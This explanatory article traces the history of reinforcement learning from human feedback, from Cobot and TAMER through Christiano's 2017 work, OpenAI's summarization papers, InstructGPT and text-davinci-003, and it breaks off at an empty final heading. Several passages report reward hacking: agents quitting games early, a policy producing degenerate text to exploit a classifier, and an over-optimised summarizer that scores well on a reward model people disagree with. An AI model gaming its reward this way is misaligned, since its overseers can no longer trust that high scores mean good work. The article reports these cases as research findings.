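# Was reinforcement learning from human feedback invented for ChatGPT?

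## What RLHF is, and what it would mean to have invented it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Much of the public first heard of RLHF through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and popular accounts often say it was invented for ChatGPT.

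OpenAI did not invent RLHF for ChatGPT. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the version that most later work builds on, which they used to train agents in video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019. On the day ChatGPT launched, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the model "using the same methods as InstructGPT", one of its earlier models, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Whether anything related was new in November 2022 depends on which part of the method one means.

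### Why the reward has to be learned

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The part of the agent that chooses what to do is the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. Its policy reads the room temperature and decides whether to switch the heater on. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the heater goes on and off at random. After many rounds, the policy settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold and leaving it off when the room is warm, because those choices brought more reward.

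The thermostat's reward takes one line of code. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model (a program that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time), and the action is a whole answer. It is hard to write code that measures whether an answer is good. A programmer could reward length, certain keywords, or overlap with a model answer, but a bad answer can score well on any of these. Trial and error makes the problem worse because it tends to find those bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which agents quit a game early to avoid losing points.

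People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to state the rule they used, even when they could not have produced either answer themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write the reward for that task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but anyone can judge the result by looking at it.

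The obvious remedy is to have a person score every attempt instead, which works for simple tasks. But a modern RL system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged direct human scoring at that scale prohibitively expensive. RLHF uses a limited number of human judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. The reward model can then score as many attempts as the training needs.

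### How the training works

The standard account of RLHF for language models comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The work started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next token of text from the internet. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that, when asked for the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would.

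Supervised fine-tuning is the first step in dealing with this. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 further to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. This stage uses no reinforcement learning. The model is given one good answer per prompt and learns to reproduce it token by token.

The next step is to collect preference comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. This stage covered about 33,000 prompts.

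The comparisons then have to become a reward, that is, a single number for each answer. For the reward model the team took a fine-tuned language model of six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and replaced its final layer, so that it read a prompt and an answer and put out one score. What links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

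P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and P approaches 1 as A's lead grows. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win.

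Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A, is 1/1.37, or 73%. The training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

- If the rater picks A, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. Training raises A's score a little and lowers B's a little, so the gap widens.
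- If the rater picks B, the model had given that choice only 27%, and the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31. Training lowers A's score and raises B's, and it pushes on each about 2.7 times as hard as in the other case.

When many raters compare the same pair and 73% choose A, the frequent, gentle pushes one way cancel the rarer, stronger pushes the other way, and the gap stays at one point. A score gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one answer to another. Any two of the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, a figure that matches the example by coincidence. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of contractors and tested them on another, the models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were in the training data. The learned preferences carried over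 to other people quite well, but those people were still contractors working under the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues do not treat their preferences as human values in general.

Reinforcement learning begins only at this stage. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. InstructGPT's RL stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. The set-up is simpler than the thermostat example because the policy gives one answer to each prompt, receives one reward for the whole answer, and then moves on to an unrelated prompt. Unlike imitation, RL lets the model learn from its own attempts,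 including poor ones, which a set of good examples cannot show it.

There is an obvious danger here. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under pressure to raise its score will find the places where the approximation is wrong. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT admits to a mild case. The people who ranked answers tended to prefer longer ones that looked more thorough, and the chatbot came out wordy. To limit this, the training adds a charge for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. The policy is trained to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

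r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the current policy, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The term π(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the prompt under the current policy, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the supervised fine-tuned model. The developers choose the number β (beta), which sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

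If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.46, so an answer with a score of 1 counts for only 0.54. In the ideal solution, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 0.2. The policy hardly changes if β is too high, and the reward model's mistakes come to dominate if it is too low. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary internet text, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

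RLHF is still used, but alongside other methods. Lambert describes it as one component of the training that follows the initial text prediction, together with supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of RL in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls that newer kind the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that standard chat-based RLHF still supplied the vast majority of the company's alignment training data at the time of Claude 4 in 2025. Anthropic has since added other methods because that data did not prepare models well enough for work with tools.

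### Three readings of "invented for ChatGPT"

Researchers define RLHF differently, and the date of its invention depends on the definition. Kaufmann and colleagues include any approach in which human feedback defines the goal of an RL agent. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserve the term for methods that collect feedback, fit a reward model to it and optimise a policy against that model. If a person rewards an agent directly by pressing a button, with no reward model, that counts as RLHF only under the broader definition.

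The method is older than its name. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, "RLHF" came into use only in papers from 2021 and 2022, as another term for what researchers had been calling preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which people now cite as the founding work on RLHF, used the older term. Dating the method by its current name would therefore wrongly place its origin only a year or so before ChatGPT.

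The claim could be about the idea of training an agent on human judgements, whatever the algorithm. This is the broadest version and the easiest to check, since one earlier agent that learned from people's approval is enough to refute it. The usual candidate is TAMER, a system from the late 2000s.

The question could also be about the recipe, which is to fit a reward model to human judgements and train a policy by RL to score well on it. The recipe has one history for agents in games and simulations and another for language models, so the question needs a separate answer for each. Someone could accept that the recipe worked for game-playing agents in 2017 and still believe that ChatGPT was its first use on language models. Even for agents, "invented" may be too strong a word for any one paper. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered their basic approach, and claimed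 as their own contribution its extension to deep RL (RL with large neural networks) and to much more complex behaviour.

The claim could also mean that ChatGPT was the first product to offer customers a model trained with RLHF. That could be true even if ChatGPT contributed nothing to the algorithm. It depends on what counts as a product. A free web page that anyone can type into counts, and by most definitions so does a paid service through which software developers send prompts to a model. OpenAI was running such a service well before November 2022.

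## Human feedback for game-playing agents and robots, up to 2017

People were training artificial agents by approval and disapproval some years before *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which lists several predecessors. Two of them borrowed clicker training from animal trainers, who teach an animal to link the sound of a clicker with a reward and then use the click itself as a reward. In 2002, Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a robotic dog and Blumberg and colleagues on a simulated one. Neither group measured the result with an explicit performance score, so it is hard to say how well the training worked.

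Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to talk. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it learned from these when to do things like propose a topic of conversation. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. Its designers, who described it in a 2006 paper, used the users' signals as the reward for a standard RL algorithm. This refutes the broadest claim about ChatGPT, since Cobot was an RL agent that took its goal from human feedback 16 years earlier.

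Also in 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal described an agent that added a person's feedback to the reward built into its task. According to Li and colleagues, the feedback made the agent learn faster.

Cobot used the human signal directly as reward, as did Thomaz and Breazeal's agent. Knox and Stone instead trained a model to predict the signal. Once the model is accurate, the agent can keep using it to choose actions after the person has left.

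### TAMER and its Tetris test

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The task supplies no reward of its own, so a move is right only if the trainer approves of it. Knox and Stone tested the system on Tetris, in which shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid and any completed row disappears. The trainer watched the agent place a piece and judged the placement while the next piece was falling. Knox and Stone (2009) published their instructions to trainers in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Trainers pressed P to approve and N to disapprove, and repeated presses made the signal stronger. If the trainer pressed nothing, the model did not change, since the trainer might have left the agent to play.

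The model described each placement by how it would change the board. It used 22 features, including the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest one, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The prediction was a weighted sum of the changes:

predicted signal = w_1 · Δf_1 + w_2 · Δf_2 + … + w_22 · Δf_22

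Here Δf_i is the change in feature i and w_i is its weight. After each human signal h, the program corrected every weight by a small step, whose size the number α (alpha) controls:

new w_i = w_i + α · (h − predicted signal) · Δf_i

Suppose all the weights start at zero, α is 0.01, and the agent places a piece that leaves two new holes. The trainer presses N once, which counts as −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weight on holes changes by 0.01 × (−1) × 2, or −0.02. After this update, two new holes lower a placement's predicted signal by 0.04. The agent uses the model to predict the signal for every legal placement and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

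TAMER chooses the move that it predicts the trainer will rate highest, without considering feedback on later moves. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already allow for a move's long-term effects when they judge it, so a Tetris placement that will cause trouble ten pieces later should draw disapproval straight away.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, five of them well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game on average. Of the programs Knox and Stone compared that learned without a trainer, the quickest starter cleared five lines in game three and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The others were still playing at random in game three but ended up far ahead. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, whereas TAMER's average had roughly peaked by game three. Most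 trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size was limiting the agent, or that a linear model could not capture what the trainers wanted.

Knox and Stone also report that the team behind the five-line program had tried another version that cleared about 42 lines by game three, which narrows TAMER's lead in speed. The team rejected that version because it had unlearned its skill by game five.

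TAMER is a less clear case of RLHF than Cobot. Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm" in the sense used in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. In that sense, an RL agent tries to maximise its total future reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. TAMER considers only the next signal. The first step in Knox and Stone's 2009 directions for turning Sarsa, a common RL algorithm, into TAMER is to set the discount factor to 0.

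TAMER resembles later RLHF in looking only one step ahead, since InstructGPT's RL stage also involved a single reward for each answer. An important difference is that TAMER has no separate policy to train. A Tetris agent can score the few dozen possible placements and take the best, but a chatbot can't score every possible answer to a question, so it needs a policy that has learned to produce good answers directly. The narrower definition that Casper and colleagues use requires human feedback, a reward model and policy optimisation. TAMER has the first two, and has the third only if picking the top-scoring move counts as optimising a policy.

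Knox and Stone extended TAMER to a second task in 2009, and others built on it for years. Its practical use was limited because someone had to keep watching and pressing keys. Li and colleagues, who had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train TAMER agents, cite earlier studies in which people gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people judge the same action differently depending on how well the learner has been doing. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore interprets each signal as a judgement of whether the action was better than the learner's current behaviour. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network that took the screen image as input. With 15 minutes of feedback, they trained an agent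 to play the Atari game Bowling better than people.

### From approval to comparisons

Other researchers wanted to avoid numbers altogether. In a 2009 simulation of chemotherapy, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had to assign a reward to a patient's death, and they chose −60. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) call such values fairly arbitrary and point out that discovering how they affect the policy takes trial and error. Saying which of two patients did better is easier than choosing such a value.

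Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at the Université Paris-Sud, turned to comparisons because of a problem in swarm robotics. A swarm's designer knows what the whole group should do, but cannot demonstrate the behaviour and does not know what reward it implies for a single robot. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the software fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then uses that function to find a new policy to demonstrate, and the cycle repeats. They tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two robots interacting.

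In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each "sensori-motor state", a cluster of similar sensor and motor readings. They scored the run with a weighted sum of those shares. To fit the weights, they searched for small values that put the preferred run at least one point ahead of its rival in every ranking, penalizing each shortfall. The Bradley–Terry model also fits scores to preferences, but it uses probabilities instead of a fixed margin.

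APRIL was designed to need fewer rankings. For each policy it could show next, the algorithm accounted for two possibilities, that the expert would prefer the new run or the best one so far. It then picked the policy with the highest expected score across the two. Akrour and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, driving a car up a steep hill and choosing doses in the chemotherapy problem. In both, APRIL took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which needs an expert to demonstrate good behaviour at the start.

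Whole demonstrations take time to watch, and longer ones are harder to compare. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) described a method in which an expert compared pairs of short runs from the same starting point. Most were ten time steps long, and those in a bicycle simulator lasted a few seconds. The method assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and tended to prefer the run closer to it. It inferred the target policy itself from the expert's choices.

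Computer programs stood in for people in APRIL's tests and in those of Wilson and colleagues. In APRIL's chemotherapy task, the program chose whichever run ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson and colleagues used a program that had access to the target policy and sometimes gave wrong answers. These experiments are good evidence that a few dozen comparisons provide enough information to solve a simple task, but they don't show whether people would answer consistently enough.

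In 2014, Akrour and colleagues addressed that problem by building a model of the user's mistakes into the algorithm. In simulation, the algorithm learned more slowly when its model underestimated the user's competence. It therefore kept showing poor behaviour, which is hard to compare, and the simulated user made more mistakes. The team also trained a Nao humanoid robot to reach positions such as a raised hand. This took ten comparisons when the task had 13 possible states and 24 comparisons when it had 20 states.

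So the method already existed on a small scale. Akrour and colleagues fitted a score to comparisons and then searched for a policy that did well on it, which comes close to even the narrower definition of RLHF. The policies were tiny by later standards. APRIL's neural networks had 37 adjustable numbers for the car task and 397 for the chemotherapy task.

### Scaling up with deep reinforcement learning

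In their June 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as Akrour et al. (2012)" and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows Wilson et al. (2012)". They said their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". By their account, the tasks in Akrour's work had been small discrete problems or had involved four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Their own tasks included controlling simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and playing Atari games in which the agent saw only the screen. They used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model.

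Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an RL algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, the software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The third keeps refitting the reward model to these comparisons and passes the updated version back to the agent.

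The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's total score goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. To reduce the number of questions needed, they trained three copies of the reward model and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

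The short clips made it practical to collect far more comparisons. The 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many as Akrour and colleagues had, but took less than ten times as much human time. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. They were told to look at the two clips and "select the one in which better things happen", and were given a short guide to what counted as good in each task. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. To keep other hints from the agent, the researchers blacked out the on-screen score and hid the signal that a game had ended.

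On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agents close to what ordinary RL achieved with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There, human feedback worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence from people is thin, however, because each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks.

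Atari games were harder, and the team used 5,500 human comparisons for each of the seven it tried. The agents learned a good deal on most of them but did not consistently match ordinary RL. In the racing game Enduro, they beat a standard RL algorithm that was given the real score. That algorithm had trouble because an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car. The human raters also rewarded progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought one- or two-second clips of that game might be too confusing to judge.

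These tasks all had a known reward to check the results against, but the team also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the backflip result does not show that an untrained person could have taught the robot.

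Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play, so it learned only part of what makes play good, and the agent optimised that part. A program supplied the comparisons, so human error was not the cause. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, so that the reward model can catch up with new behaviour.

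Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day of computing, plus about $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Since the labour now cost about as much as the computing, the researchers saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of comparisons further.

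## Human feedback for language models, 2019 to November 2022

The agents in the 2017 experiments began by acting more or less at random, which would not work for text. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are more than 10^112 possible 24-token passages, nearly all of them nonsense. A policy that picked tokens at random would almost never write anything worth comparing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, instead started from GPT-2, which had already learned to write by predicting text from the internet.

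Their reward model also began as a copy of GPT-2, because it had to understand the text it scored. PPO treats each token as an action, but the reward model gave one score to the finished passage, whereas the 2017 reward model had scored every moment of a clip. Raters chose the best of four passages, so that they read each prompt once for several options. With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

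P(rater picks i) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

If all four passages have equal scores, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. If one passage scores one point higher than each of the other three, its chance is 2.72/5.72, or 48%. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

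Other researchers had already used human judgements as a reward for text. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cite Kreutzer and colleagues' 2018 work on translation and Jaques and colleagues' 2019 work on dialogue, and they took the KL penalty from Jaques. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward function to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer against it. Ziegler's team described its own contribution as combining reward learning with large pretrained models and the KL penalty.

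For text, the penalty limits errors in the reward model and also keeps the writing coherent. In one test, the team replaced the human rater with a program that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognise positive writing. Without the penalty, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program scored highly. With the penalty, the policy had to stay close to a model that wrote ordinary fiction, so it could raise its score only by writing cheerful sentences that still read like a novel. Human raters could then judge the style alone.

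### Happy endings and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the first two tasks, it read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. Raters chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Training on about 5,000 comparisons per task produced models that raters preferred to the original for 88% of excerpts in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Raters also preferred the happiness model 77% of the time to one trained on the review program's scores, so the human comparisons had added information that those scores lacked.

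The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, with 60,000 comparisons for each. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. These figures overstate the model's ability, because it had learned mostly to copy whole sentences, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters liked the summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even more than the model's.

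Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. Copied sentences are usually true to the source, and a rater can check them quickly. When the researchers examined 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 from a model that had only imitated human summaries. So the raters had some reason for their choices, but they were not rewarding what the researchers meant by a good summary. In four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters 38% to 46% of the time.

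The team blamed part of this on collecting comparisons continuously while the model trained. By the time they spotted a careless rater, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. They planned to collect future data in batches.

One night a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pushed the model towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

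### Better summaries, and a reward model pushed too far

Much of the improvement in the next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), came from managing the raters. The team sent out comparisons in batches, trained raters with detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The team trained its models only on Reddit posts because copying the opening of a news article already summarizes it too well for news to be a useful test.

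The models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate summaries that people had written for their own posts. The team then fitted a reward model to about 65,000 comparisons and trained the policy against it with PPO. This process already included all the stages of training for InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced about 16 months later.

Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, and length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and imitation models at 6.7 billion parameters. Even after a correction for length, raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries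 to the human ones about 65% of the time. That model also summarized news articles nearly as well as a model trained on them, although it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues found that RLHF beat imitation of the summaries available on Reddit, many of them careless. Their raters had spent thousands of hours on the project, and the team could not afford to have people spend similar time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The result therefore doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of a rater's time than writing good ones.

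The team also tested what happens when a policy optimises the reward model too hard. They trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first, but as the penalty weakened further they got worse, while the reward model predicted that they were still getting better. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

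Summarising a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, an over-optimised policy wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts repeated many of the same odd phrases, including the misspelling, but still gave the rough gist of each post. This policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had held their happiness model at 10, for passages about half as long.

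The final reward model had a milder fault, which was that it undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. The team asked raters to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When an edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

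### InstructGPT

Summaries were a convenient test, but they made up only about 4% of what customers asked OpenAI's models to do. Nearly half of the requests were for original text such as stories, and others were for brainstorming, answers to questions, rewriting or chat. Ouyang and colleagues applied the 2020 method to all these kinds of request in the InstructGPT paper of March 2022. They say their approach follows the two summarization papers, and they describe their work as "a direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks.

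OpenAI trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The contractors' rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons would.

The best-known result is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters still preferred the small InstructGPT when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples of the task. GPT-3 works best with such examples, and most customers' instructions did not include them. The original test prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models and wrote prompts to suit them, so the team repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

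Raters judged how well an answer served the request, and GPT-3 often failed to treat the request as a request at all. Their preference for the small model therefore doesn't mean it was more capable than GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers, so the reward model and RL contributed a good deal beyond imitation. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When a prompt asked for respectful language, they produced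 about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they did no better on tests of social bias. The RL stage for the largest model used about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues thought the greatest limitation of the InstructGPT models might be that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The raters' instructions contributed to this because they prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. The models also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model offered several theories. Other answers hedged needlessly, probably because raters were told to reward modesty about what the model knew.

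### Which of OpenAI's models had trained with RL

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, some weeks before the paper came out. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, called RLHF "an existing technique" that the company had helped pioneer. It also said that InstructGPT models were now the default on OpenAI's API, which developers use to send prompts to its models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reported that select customers had been trying the models since 2021.

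Press reports immediately linked the new default to human feedback. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described people rating the model's answers, and in February InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) used the name RLHF. Readers could easily conclude from these reports that OpenAI's customers had been using RLHF models since January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT.

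That conclusion is probably wrong. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its announcement that the models on the API were trained with "a similar but slightly different training method" that used the same human feedback data, but few people noticed. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher acknowledged that one of these models, text-davinci-002, had not been trained with RLHF. The researcher had spent months attributing the model's odd behaviour to RLHF, and nobody had objected.

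OpenAI then published a "Model index for researchers" that listed the method for each model. It has since taken the page down, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reproduce its entries for the main models. The following record combines those entries with what Ouyang and colleagues wrote about the first version.

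| Model on OpenAI's API | Available from | Human data used in training | RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT version | January 2021 | Example answers to imitate | No |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | Example answers, plus model answers with top ratings (FeedME) | No |
| text-davinci-002 | Later in 2022 | Example answers, plus model answers with top ratings (FeedME) | No |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Comparisons, through a reward model (PPO) | Yes |

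FeedME stands for "feedback made easy". Raters score answers from existing models on a scale of 1 to 7, OpenAI keeps those that score 7, and the new model learns to imitate them along with answers that people wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, and the new model learns nothing from the answers that scored below 7. FeedME therefore doesn't meet Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF, or Kaufmann and colleagues' broader one, which also requires an RL agent.

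The boundary is less sharp than it appears in the table. Training a model to imitate only the best of its own answers is close to an RL step in which a top-rated answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. But FeedME's answers mostly came from other models. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, told a reader that they came from a "mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from models that had only been pretrained. Some of those earlier models may have been trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 picked up some of RLHF's effects indirectly. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to tell.

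If a paid service for developers counts as a product, ChatGPT was not the first product with RLHF. On OpenAI's own record, text-davinci-003 preceded it by two days, on 28 November 2022. For ten months before that, human feedback had shaped the company's default models without the RL step. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* found text-davinci-003 a "meaningful improvement" on text-davinci-002, with longer and more detailed answers, and recommended the older model to anyone who wanted brevity. The extra length fits the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues had found in their reward model, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Scale AI had an interest in the subject, since it supplied raters for all three of the OpenAI papers.

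### Anthropic and DeepMind

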